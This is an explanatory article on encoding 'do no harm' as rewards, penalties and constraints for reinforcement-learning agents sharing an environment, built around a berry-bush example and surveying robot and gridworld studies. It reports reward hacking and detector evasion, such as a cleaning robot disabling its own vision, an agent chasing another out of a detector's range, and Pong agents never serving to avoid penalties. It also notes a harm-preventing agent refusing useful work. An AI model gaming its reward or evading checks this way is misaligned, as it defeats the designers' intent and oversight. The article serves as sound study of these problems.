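# Turning harm-avoidance principles into rewards and penalties for agents that share an environment

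## What must be decided to turn "do no harm" into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores what it did. Over many attempts, training shifts the agent towards whatever earns more reward. If the reward counts parcels delivered and a second agent stands in the doorway, the first agent will learn to treat the second in whatever way gets the most parcels through, harmful or not. A principle such as "do no harm" affects training only once someone has turned it into numbers or limits that the training procedure can use, which requires several decisions.

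### Agents, rewards and a berry bush

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, such as "at a ripe bush, pick". Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards. Researchers often discount the return so that later rewards count for less. For example, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines each agent's return as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, one berry a day for three days is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

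The standard model for several agents acting in one environment is a Markov game, which *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) traces to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 and Michael Littman's of 1994. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities with which the agents' joint action leads from one state to the next, and a separate reward function for each agent. For example, when two delivery robots share a corridor, their positions are the state, and each robot's progress depends on where both of them move. One robot's reward may depend on what the other does, but the definition doesn't require that reward to fall when the other robot ends up worse off.

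A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) writes this, slightly simplified here, as Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ, where V is expected return and π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policies. If both corridor robots keep to the right, neither gains by switching to the left alone, so keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is keeping left. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for anyone.

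In this invented example, a bush has 6 berries. Agent A arrives first and takes 0, 2, 4 or 6 of them, and agent B eats the rest. Each berry is worth 1 to whoever eats it, and B starves if it gets fewer than 2.

| Berries A takes | A's task reward | Berries B eats | B's task reward | Does B starve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

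The task reward is the reward an agent gets for its own goal, before anyone adds a rule about harm. With task reward alone, A takes 6. B has no choice to make, so this is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A has learned the policy that maximizes its reward, so training has not failed. The table has no separate number for B's starvation, so someone has to supply one or rule out the last row by other means.

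### What the principle asks for

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known statement of the harm principle in *On Liberty* in 1859, writing that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. People therefore answer to society for conduct that damages the interests of others, but not for conduct that concerns only themselves. But Mill did not think that every loss to others justified a penalty. A candidate who wins a competitive examination benefits from the losers' disappointment, and Mill saw no ground there for interfering. Similarly, if A gets to the berry bush first and B goes a little short, it is not obvious that a rule should punish A.

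Medical ethics has a narrower duty, non-maleficence, which is the duty not to inflict harm, as distinct from beneficence, the duty to do good. The nineteenth-century physician Auguste François Chomel is said to have taught that the first law of treatment is not to do harm and that doing good comes second. At the bush, non-maleficence might require A to leave B enough to live on. If B was already starving when A arrived, beneficence might require A to look for food for B, but non-maleficence would not. Whoever writes the reward has to know which duty is meant, because a penalty for causing starvation and a bonus for preventing it can train quite different agents.

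Neither duty means anything definite until someone defines harm. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), defined it as a setback to interests, and for criminal law he counted only setbacks that also wrong the person who suffers them. He separated welfare interests, such as staying alive, health and a minimum income, from ulterior interests, such as writing a good novel or raising a family. Staying alive is a welfare interest of B's, and it takes 2 berries. If A takes 4, B gets 2 instead of 6, so it loses berries it would have liked but still survives. Feinberg's categories help a designer see that difference, but they have no weights, and a reward function needs weights or at least an order of priority.

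### Weld and Etzioni's four questions

The problem of building such a principle into a machine predates current training methods. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics (1942) forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, so it combines non-maleficence with a strong duty of beneficence. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) used the law to raise four questions: how to formalise harm, how an agent can avoid harmful actions without unmanageable computation, how to resolve conflicts between avoiding harm and the agent's goals, and when an agent should stop a human from harming herself. Two cases motivated these questions. In one, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In the other, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes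 irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

"The First Law of Robotics" formalises "do no harm" as two constraints for a planning program. Under "dont-disturb", a condition that holds at the start must still hold after every action in the plan. One such condition is that every file either exists or has a copy on tape. "Restore" is weaker and requires only that the condition hold again at the end, so an agent may uncompress a file if it compresses it afterwards. Both constraints use the state of the world when the agent receives its command as the reference point, so the agent must not add new damage but need not repair what was already broken.

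To keep the computation manageable, the planner checks the effects of each action against each constraint before adding the action to the plan. If it finds a conflict, it can ignore an effect that was already true at the start, prevent a conditional side effect, make the effect harmless (for example, by copying a file to tape before deleting it), or reject the action. Weld and Etzioni strictly ranked dont-disturb constraints above the user's orders, and the user's orders above restore constraints, when they conflict.

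Weld and Etzioni were far less sure about preventing self-harm. An agent could in principle apply the same constraints to other people's conduct, but it does not know what those people are trying to do and might tidy up while they are still working. They guessed that users would find this "extremely annoying". They also saw that an agent with a duty to prevent harm might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

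The definition rests on an explicit assumption that the agent is the only cause of change in the world, and this is its weak point when agents share an environment. Suppose A plans under the constraint that B's basket stay full, and a third agent empties it. A's plan then violates the constraint as defined, because the basket was full at the start and no longer is, even though A never touched it. When there are several actors, the rule needs to account for who caused a change as well as what changed.

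Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks states of the world, but set the idea aside because finding the best plan can mean examining every plan. A reward function does much the same job as a utility function. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) replied to them in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* by combining rewards with safety constraints. They used Markov decision processes, the single-agent form of the Markov game, for agents working in teams with humans, and added four types of constraint that forbid or require particular behaviour. Their algorithm changes the standard calculation of the best policy so that the agent obeys the constraints, and they proved it correct.

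### Asimov's First Law in robots and in a grid

Roboticists later built the First Law into physical machines. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in a 220 by 180 cm arena with a virtual hole 60 cm square. One robot was the rescuer, and another, which could not sense the hole, stood in for a human. Every half second, the rescuer's software simulated about 30 possible next moves, each 10 seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to every robot in the arena.

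The researchers explained the rule with a hand-set scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human. In their illustration, standing still scores 0 for the robot and 10 for the human, who walks into the hole, while swerving into the human's path scores 4 for both because they collide at low speed. Under the rule, the robot chooses the collision. If the rule only forbade injuring anyone, the robot could not cause the collision and would let the human fall, so the two halves of Asimov's sentence conflict even in this simple case.

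With no other robot present, the rescuer avoided the hole every time. With one stand-in human, it intercepted the stand-in every time. Winfield and colleagues don't report how many runs either trial had, so these perfect scores are hard to weigh. In the third trial, two stand-ins headed for the hole together, and the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of 33 runs. Winfield reports in a Robohub post, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), that it rescued one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In the failures, the robot had time to save one stand-in, but it set off towards one, switched to the other and arrived too late for either. A tie-breaking rule might well have prevented this, but the team chose not to write one because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide such a rule.

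Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two humanoid NAO robots to extend the method to all three of Asimov's laws, which add obedience and self-preservation to the First. They computed safety from the distance d, in metres, between a robot and a dangerous spot, as 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), which is close to 0 at the spot and close to 1 half a metre away. If the predicted safety of the human stand-in was above 0.75, the program scored an action by the robot's own safety and its obedience to orders. At 0.75 or below, it scored the action only by the stand-in's safety. In four experiments, the robot protected itself when nothing else was at stake, walked into danger when ordered to, and abandoned both its own errand and an order so that it could intercept the stand-in. Vanderelst and Winfield plot five trials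 for the first experiment and give no separate count for the others. They call the two constants in the safety formula arbitrary and report that other values gave qualitatively similar results.

In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, University of Bergen students Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot and a human on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of them lava. To apply the law, they defined injuring as moving onto a tile occupied by a human, allowing harm as letting the human step onto lava, and inaction as making no attempt to stop her. The robot could see which way the human faced and how near she was to lava, but not where she was going, so the students classed six tiles from lava as low danger and four or fewer as high.

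In one variation, the robot blocked the human even though her route passed close to the lava without crossing it. This didn't violate the law as the students had written it, because their definition of harm didn't cover a person's freedom to walk where she likes. A shorter threshold for intervening would have reduced interference with people who were safe, but left the robot less time for real rescues. Alvarez and colleagues ran their two main scenarios "numerous times" and report no count or success rate, so the work is better evidence about definitions than about performance. They also ask whether a robot that tries to prevent harm and fails has broken the law. Anyone designing a reward function has to settle that question, because the function must reward either the attempt or the outcome.

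People wrote the rules that restrain these machines, and the software applied them to simulated futures without learning any of them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes both generations of Winfield's robots as combining several measures, such as the human's distance from danger and the robot's distance from its goal, in a weighted sum and picking the option with the highest score. This partly resembles reward maximisation, but the description omits the threshold in the later robots, below which no amount of obedience or self-protection counts. Explicit rules have the clear advantage that other people can check them. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied formal verification, a mathematical check of a program's possible behaviour, to the e-puck rescuer's decision procedure. A trained policy contains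 no line of code for protecting the human, so its designers have to put the principle into the reward or the limits beforehand and test afterwards what the agent learned.

### The decisions behind any encoding

Six decisions recur in this work, and anyone who writes a rule for the berry bush has to make them too, if only by default.

The designer must decide whose losses count. The Bergen students protected members of a software class called "Human". At the bush, B is the obvious candidate, but a designer might also include A itself or a forager who arrives tomorrow. The designer must then decide whether B's mild hunger matters or only its starvation.

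The designer must then choose a baseline, the situation B's outcome is compared with. Weld and Etzioni used the initial state of the world. B has no berries then, so it loses none even if A takes all 6. The idea behind counterfactual harm is to compare B's outcome with what it would have been if A had taken nothing. On that baseline, A's taking 4 berries leaves B with 4 fewer. If the baseline is bare survival, A does harm only by taking all 6.

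Any definition of harm needs a detector, which is code that recognises harm when it occurs. In a toy world, "B has eaten fewer than 2 berries" is easy to compute. The grid robot that blocked a safe pedestrian had a detector that responded to closeness to danger, because it had no access to where the pedestrian was going, which was what its designers cared about.

The rule can either penalize harm or forbid it. Penalizing it requires a harm penalty, which is a negative reward given when harm is detected, and a penalty weight, which multiplies the harm penalty before it is added to the task reward. Taking 6 berries instead of 4 earns A 2 more in task reward, so if the total weighted penalty for starving B is less than 2, A will still empty the bush. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints forbid harm, so no gain in task reward can offset it.

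The designer also has to decide which agents to penalize. This is easy when A is the only picker, but harder when agents cause harm jointly. If two agents took 3 berries each, B would starve, although either of them alone would have left B enough.

Finally, someone has to make all these choices. Weld and Etzioni noted that users may have different notions of harm, and saw this as a reason not to build one notion into an agent's reflexes. Vanderelst and Winfield picked constants they called arbitrary, which is reasonable in a demonstration with two robots but much harder to justify when the constant determines how many berries B gets.

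Researchers who train agents with rewards have answered these questions in five main ways. The first is to list harmful events and attach a penalty to each, so that A loses points when B starves. The second adds a share of B's welfare to A's own reward. The third penalises A only for how much worse off it leaves B than a stated baseline, which requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. The fourth forbids harm, so that no number of berries can make up for B's starvation. The fifth leaves the penalty to other agents or an institution, whose response to A's actions can leave A worse off for emptying the bush.

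## Penalising a written list of harmful events

The most direct way to put harm into a reward is to write down the harmful events that can happen in a particular scenario, write a detector for each, and subtract a fixed amount whenever a detector fires. The agent's reward at each step is then

task reward − w₁d₁ − w₂d₂ − … − wₙdₙ

where dₖ is 1 if the detector for event k fires and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the penalty weight for that event. A delivery robot's list might have two lines: "hit a person, 100" and "blocked a doorway for more than ten seconds, 5".

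The best argument for this approach is that people can read the rule. Someone who thinks blocked doorways matter more can point to the penalty of 5 and propose 20, without knowing how training works. Engineers can test the doorway detector before training by parking a simulated robot in a doorway for eleven seconds. If the trained robot later does something bad, they can check whether the event was on the list and, if it was, whether the detector fired. The Bergen students' definition of harm was only a few lines long, so it is easy to see why their robot could block a person who was in no danger.

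### From a principle to a score

Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, turns principles into scores in nine small simulated environments, one of them a warm-up. Each environment is a grid with 5 by 5 open tiles. The scores are an injury penalty, penalties for too little and too much food or drink in the body, two performance scores for collecting gold and silver, and a cooperation score. Each scenario uses only the scores it needs, sometimes with additions such as points for eating or a small penalty for moving.

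In the Danger Tiles scenario, the principle is to stay out of dangerous situations, and the harmful event is stepping on a dangerous tile. A detector only has to compare the agent's position with the map. The agent gains points for food and loses points for injury. The Predators scenario uses the same two scores, but its dangers are predators that wander at random. A predator that steps onto an agent stays there until the agent moves away.

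Food Homeostasis turns "too much of a good thing is bad" into two thresholds. The agent can observe how much food is in its body, and it loses points whenever that level is below the lower threshold or above the upper one.

The Food Sharing scenario is about greed. Two agents share one food tile that never runs out, but only one of them can eat at a time. Each agent gains points for eating and loses points for its own hunger and for moving. It also earns a cooperation score each time it lets the other agent eat, but stepping aside earns no such score if the other agent wanders off without eating. The Bergen students left open whether to reward the attempt or the outcome, and for this scenario Pihlakas chose the outcome.

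These benchmarks test harm to others less than a reader might assume from their scores. In Danger Tiles and Predators, the injury is to the agent itself, and only Food Sharing scores how one agent treats another. A related design document, *Descriptions of the new gridworlds experiments*, comes closer to "do no harm" with a circular track on which an agent earns points for moving clockwise and loses points, under a "human harm" heading, for driving over tiles that represent people. The document lists these experiments as still to be done.

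The document also lets designers choose the shape of a penalty. The penalty for an agent's food shortage can be constant or proportional to the shortage, and a separate penalty can apply if the agent dies. At the berry bush, a constant penalty on A would be the same whether B was one berry short of survival or two, while a proportional penalty would be twice as large in the second case.

Pihlakas argues against adding fixed penalties to an unlimited task reward. If the penalty for an injury is 100 and the reward for a gold coin is 1, an agent comes out ahead by causing an injury to collect 101 coins. He would let many safety penalties grow exponentially as the agent moves further from the safe range, so that the agent could still trade small lapses for reward, but the penalty for large ones would soon exceed any likely gain. He would treat some other safety rules as hard limits on the pursuit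 of performance. This is closer to forbidding harm, which researchers have tested in the survival game Craftax and in MoralityGym, a set of moral dilemmas for trained agents.

### What the baseline agents learned

Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three neural network designs. He trained every version from scratch 100 times per scenario, for about a million steps each time, and tested it on layouts it had not seen. He compared these agents with one that moved at random, one that followed handwritten rules, and the language model GPT-4o-mini, which could learn from its earlier moves and rewards. The table gives average scores, and each range covers the different versions of one algorithm.

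| Scenario | Random | Handwritten rules | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Tiles | −1.15 | 19.89 | 19.47 to 19.81 | −0.98 to 10.06 | −1.22 to −0.83 | 19.85 |
| Predators | −3.81 | 18.19 | 19.00 to 19.16 | −46.44 to −22.12 | −49.22 to −13.89 | −67.25 |
| Food Homeostasis | −90.75 | 8.20 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −92.35 to −92.28 | −92.33 to −92.29 | −92.75 |
| Food Sharing | −87.45 | 41.50 | −87.34 to −81.79 | −90.08 to −88.87 | −89.35 to −88.99 | 11.35 |

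The handwritten rules earned a positive score in all four scenarios, so a positive score is possible in each. The trained agents' scores depended heavily on the algorithm, and some agents failed to learn to be careful despite a clear rule and a working detector. In Predators, DQN did slightly better than the handwritten rules, while PPO and A2C did far worse than moving at random. In Danger Tiles, A2C's scores were all a little below zero, which is presumably worse than an agent would get by standing still on a safe tile.

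Food Sharing was hard for all three algorithms when the layout changed. With one fixed layout for training and testing, DQN's best version reached −5.50 and PPO's best −3.64, still far below the 48.50 that the handwritten rules earned there. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.35 on changing layouts, much better than the trained agents, but Pihlakas could run only one trial of it per scenario, and it is a small model from 2024.

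An average can also hide the failures that matter most. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN agents did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. The table also adds the food and injury scores together, so an agent could raise its total by eating more or by getting hurt less. Judging whether the injury penalty worked requires the injury score on its own.

### Where the list could come from

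Someone still has to decide which events go on the list. For a project at the tenth AI Safety Camp, a research programme held from January to April 2025, Pihlakas proposed starting from values that anthropologists have found across many cultures. He suggested making a table that describes each value, when it applies, how an agent should meet it, and what measurable evidence would show that the agent has met it, which is close to a specification for a detector.

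He thought the values would need adapting for machines. People need autonomy, but an AI agent may not, so the agent's list would instead include supporting people's autonomy. An assistant that did everything its user might want before being asked could fail to support the user's autonomy while scoring well on helpfulness.

One commenter on the proposal was not excited by gridworlds because they start with the high-level objects that people are supposed to value and leave out the low-level structure from which a learner would have to work out those values in the real world. If a tile is labelled "human", for example, the agent doesn't have to recognise a human for itself. The commenter also thought that a value such as achievement might need a complex environment, because something has to distinguish fine shades of achievement. And where people disagree about a value, nobody knows what standard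 the benchmark should meet.

Pihlakas replied that when an agent fails in a complex environment, researchers can't tell whether it misunderstood what it saw or had the wrong priorities, and that people without money can't run expensive simulations. He planned to start simple and add detail, for instance by layering facial expressions over the grid or letting agents exchange messages. This approach is good for testing whether a given penalty changes behaviour, but poor for testing whether an agent can recognise harm that nobody has labelled.

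The project's experiments don't settle the disagreement. In the first, an assistant supported two simulated humans with identical values and starting conditions, but could help only one at a time, chosen at random. One became stable and the other collapsed, although both received equal help on average. In its summary for AI Safety Camp, the team suggests that early bad timing may have lasting effects and says that firm conclusions need more trials. The second experiment put a language model in charge of supporting characters in a simulated workplace, and the summary includes no measured result for it. As described, neither experiment trained an agent on penalties taken from the list of values.

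### The arithmetic at the berry bush

In the berry bush example, the designer's list can have a single entry that penalises A by P if B starves. If the detector for starvation is perfect, A earns 6 − P by emptying the bush and 4 by taking 4 berries, so P must exceed 2 for A to prefer taking 4. Raising P from 3 to 300 doesn't change A's behaviour once it has learned the best policy.

Suppose the detector catches only one starvation in four. Emptying the bush then earns 6 − P/4 on average, so P must exceed 8. The penalty has to be larger because training responds to the average reward, and A goes unpunished three times out of four. In general, if the detector catches a fraction q of starvations, P must exceed 2/q.

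False alarms make the penalty harder to choose. Suppose the same detector also fires by mistake one time in ten when A takes 4 berries, but never when A takes 2 or none. Taking 4 now earns 4 − P/10 on average, and for this to beat 6 − P/4, P must exceed about 13.3. But if P is above 20, taking 4 earns less than the 2 that A can get safely, so A takes only 2 and leaves berries that B doesn't need to survive. The designer would need to know both error rates to set P between 13.3 and 20. Researchers have developed several methods for setting penalties when nobody knows such figures in advance.

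### Harms that nobody listed

This arithmetic doesn't help with events that are missing from the list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the classic statement of this problem, which it called negative side effects. In its example, a robot must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. A designer who has thought of the vase can penalise knocking it over, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to foresee every such event. An agent that gets no penalty for some kind of damage may do a great deal of it for a tiny gain in its task.

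The rule about starvation at the bush has the same weakness. If A takes its 4 berries by breaking off the branch they grow on, the bush will produce fewer berries next year. The detector doesn't trigger because B still gets the 2 berries it needs today.

The benchmarks by Pihlakas include an accidental example. In a scenario about sustainability, food regrows more slowly when little is left and doesn't regrow at all once it is gone. The agent with handwritten rules scored 0.64, while the agent that moved at random scored 9.04. Pihlakas had used the same rules in every scenario. They covered eating and staying within healthy limits but didn't adequately cover leaving food to regrow. The random agent took a while to find food, which spread across the map in the meantime.

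A list can also give an agent a reason to interfere with the detectors. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision. If the starvation detector only covers the area around the bush, A could chase B out of range and then eat everything.

The case for a written list is strong in simulations. Designers place every object in a 5 by 5 grid, so they can list all or nearly all of the harmful events. In larger environments, they can add an entry after each failure, and many entries will be reusable. Amodei and colleagues themselves noted that knocking over furniture is probably bad in a wide variety of tasks. A more general penalty is also hard to design. As they pointed out, an agent that loses points for any departure from the initial state will also resist changes that other agents make. A more careful choice of baseline can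 avoid that problem, but it requires estimating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

The reply is weaker outside simulations. If designers add a line to the list after each failure, somebody has already been harmed, and designers can't write a test for an event that hasn't occurred to them.

### Avoiding the penalty by doing nothing

Even a complete list can lead to behaviour that its designer did not want. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents to play the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. A player normally gets +1 for putting the ball past the opponent and −1 for missing it. To encourage cooperation, the researchers changed the rule so that both players got −1 whenever either missed, and no event earned a positive reward.

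The players learned to cooperate. In 10 test games, they hit the ball an average of 655 times per point, against about 7 under the ordinary rule, though the first figure is very uncertain because its standard deviation was 543. They also took longer to serve. The player who has just scored must press "fire" to serve, and cooperative players took an average of 393 frames to do so, compared with 114 for competitive players.

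That second number is what one would expect if the players never chose to serve. During testing, the software replaced 1% of the agents' choices with random ones, and "fire" was one of four possible actions, so a random "fire" came up about once in 400 frames. Not serving was the safest policy available because a ball that is out of play can't be lost.

Tampuu and colleagues also varied the reward for scoring from −1 to +1, while keeping the penalty for a miss at −1. Players stopped choosing to serve once the reward for scoring dropped to 0. The long, cooperative rallies the researchers wanted appeared only when the reward was −0.75 or lower. At rewards between 0 and −0.75, players avoided serving but still averaged only 4 to 6 hits per point.

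One response is to remove the evasive option. Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?* reports that when the researchers forced the players to serve, they faced each other and kept the ball going in a straight line indefinitely. Another is to penalise idleness, as Pihlakas does with hunger. If two agents in Food Sharing each keep away from the food tile to let the other eat, they lose points until one of them eats.

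A third reply is that Pong is unusual because the agents had no task reward. At the bush, A gets 0 for doing nothing and 4 for taking 4 berries, so a penalty for starving B gives it no reason to stay at home. This is correct but incomplete, because the effect of a task reward depends on what earns it. When Tampuu and colleagues rewarded players for scoring, they served sooner, and their rallies fell back to between 4 and 8 hits because the only reward was for beating the other player.

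### When one agent always gives way

A rule can also apply equally to all agents and still leave one of them with the whole burden of complying. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid on conflicting paths. The agents started face to face in one version, and their paths crossed at a right angle in the other. Both agents had the same reward for reaching the far side, the same large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and the same small penalty for every frame before they arrived.

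One agent learned to go straight to its target, while the other did all the avoiding, stepping aside in the first version and waiting in the second. Which agent took which role depended on which happened to find the reward for arriving first.

Reddi and Vinnicombe explain this with three payoffs. An agent that goes straight and arrives gets r_s, an agent that avoids the other gets r_a, and an agent that collides gets r_d, where r_s > r_a > r_d. An agent's best response is to avoid the other if the other goes straight, because r_a > r_d, and to go straight if the other avoids, because r_s > r_a. One agent going straight while the other avoids is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and both avoiding is not. Biologists call this the hawk-dove game.

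A larger collision penalty would not help the agent that gives way. It lowers r_d, which was already the worst payoff, and leaves the order of the three unchanged. If r_s is 10 and r_a is 8, the agents receive 10 and 8 whether the collision penalty is 50 or 5,000. The payoffs make this outcome unsurprising, but Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report how many times they repeated the training, so their paper is better evidence that it can happen than of how often it does.

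Someone who favours lists can answer that the rule worked, since it was about collisions and the agents learned to avoid them. Waiting a few frames is a small loss, and human traffic also depends on one party giving way. If the designer also cares about fairness, that is a second principle and needs its own entry on the list.

The designer could penalise an agent for going first too often. The detector would have to store earlier crossings, and the agents would need to observe that record to learn to take turns. A bonus for giving way is simpler and resembles the cooperation score in Food Sharing. If the agent that lets the other pass receives an extra r_s − r_a (2 points in the example), both agents earn 10, but one of them still always waits.

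## Rewarding agents for how others fare

A designer who expects any list of harms to be incomplete can instead make an agent's reward depend on how others fare. If agent A's reward includes a share of everything agent B will eat this year and next, breaking a branch off the berry bush lowers A's reward, even without a rule against breaking branches.

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, make a similar argument about robots that share a space with people and animals. A reward based on welfare can also distinguish bad side effects from welcome ones. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, build on a remark by Amodei and colleagues that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. For example, rewarding a robot for the residents' welfare gives it a reason to mop up a puddle on the floor, whereas penalizing it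 for any change to the room would discourage it from doing so.

### The caring coefficient

In the basic method of *Be Considerate*, one agent finishes its task and others then act in whatever state it has left behind. At every step but the last, the agent gets α₁r₁, where r₁ is its task reward. On the last step it gets

α₁r₁ + γα₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

where s′ is the final state and γ is the discount factor. Each V is a value function, which gives the return somebody can expect from a given state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that this value function is the right one. The sum is therefore the average future return of whoever comes next. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. With α₂ = 0 the agent ignores everybody else, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward.

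Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a grid where each agent must fetch wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, build a box there and leave. In one version, two agents work at the same time, and the first gets α₂ times the second's reward at every step. The second agent follows a fixed policy.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
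|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits and lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile for the first agent once α₂ exceeds 1/90. If the first agent also waits, it loses another 8 points and saves the second agent 8, so waiting is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1, but the combined total doesn't improve. A very small coefficient was therefore enough to prevent the serious harm here, and raising it above 1 only moved the inconvenience from one agent to the other. In the version where the agents take turns, a high enough coefficient made the first agent carry spare materials to the factory for the second, even though the second agent would have lost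 fewer points by fetching them itself.

The average can be high despite a disaster that is unlikely or that affects only one person. The worst-case form replaces the average with the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero. In a small example, several agents will each want to play with a doll, and the acting agent chooses where to leave it. It leaves the doll near most of the others if it is rewarded for the average, but if it is rewarded for the worst case, it picks the spot that makes the longest walk to the doll as short as possible.

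### What A does at the bush

Suppose A's reward is its own berries plus *a* times B's berries. Each berry A leaves behind subtracts 1 from its reward and adds *a*, so A takes all 6 when *a* is below 1 and none when *a* is above 1. At exactly 1, all four choices give A the same reward. No value of *a* makes A prefer to take 4, the choice that feeds A best without starving B.

| Berries A takes | Own berries + a × B's berries | Own berries + a × the smaller share |
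|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6a | 0 |
| 2 | 2 + 4a | 2 + 2a |
| 4 | 4 + 2a | 4 + 2a |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

The problem is that this reward counts B's sixth berry as much as either of the two that keep B alive. The all-or-nothing result goes away if each further berry is worth less than the one before. Suppose the first berry is worth 1 to whoever eats it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A then takes 6 berries if a is below about 0.58, 4 if a is between 0.58 and 1, 2 if a is between 1 and about 1.73, and none if a is higher.

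A designer can also keep the berries equal in value and add the smaller of the two shares, multiplied by a, to A's reward. A takes 4 once a exceeds 1, and no larger value makes it take fewer. This outcome is partly luck. The smaller share is 2 whether A takes 2 or 4, so A prefers 4. If B needed 3 berries to survive, A would still take 4, and B would starve.

### Swapping places

The formulas so far assume that someone can supply B's value function. Empathic DQN, the method of Bussmann and colleagues, estimates it from the agent's own experience. Ordinary DQN learns a function Q, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each action in each state. Empathic DQN learns this function and then constructs an imagined state in which the agent and its neighbour have changed places. The highest value of Q in the imagined state stands in for the neighbour's welfare. A second function, from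 which the agent chooses its actions, learns to predict

β × (r + γ max Q(s′)) + (1 − β) × γ max Q(s′ with places swapped)

where r is the reward the agent has just received and β is a selfishness weight between 0 and 1. At β = 1 this is ordinary DQN.

In the first experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns 1 point for each step it stays in operation, up to 500 steps, and its reward includes no term for the cat. Selfish robots harmed the cat most often and also survived longest, because the cat was the only danger in the room and left once harmed. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it.

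This is good evidence that concern for others can replace a list of penalties, though it is an average over five training runs in a very small world. Robots with an explicit penalty of 100 for harming the cat also harmed it less, so the benefit of swapping places was that nobody had to specify that penalty.

The second experiment had nine batteries, each worth 0.1 less to its collector than the one before. The robot and a simulated human ended up closest to equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

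Swapping places works in the cat example because the cat and the robot can hurt each other in the same way. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not. If A were a machine that collected berries but never ate, it could imagine itself in B's place and recognize that it would have fewer points, but not that B could starve.

### Need and inequality

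Another version ties one agent's reward to another's bodily needs. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, start from agents that try to keep an internal state, such as energy, at a healthy level. An agent's drive D is its distance from that level, and its reward is proportional to the fall in D from one step to the next. To couple two agents, they define the first agent's drive as its own plus half of its partner's:

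D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

They modelled their first experiment on studies of capuchin monkeys that pass food through a mesh. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it on, while its partner can do nothing. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, and the episode fails if either agent stays low for 10 steps. The researchers compared four conditions, varying whether the first agent could observe its partner's energy and whether its drive included its partner's drive.

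Observing the partner's need made almost no difference on its own. The agent rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short. With coupled drives, it passed food and both agents stayed alive much longer. An agent that had the coupling but couldn't see its partner's energy passed food very often, apparently to be safe, while an agent that had the coupling and could see its partner's energy passed food mainly when that energy was low. The same differences appeared when the agents could move along a line or around a field. Reinforcement learning theory predicts this, since information that doesn't affect reward gives an agent no reason to help. Designers therefore can't assume that a better view of others' suffering will make an agent kinder.

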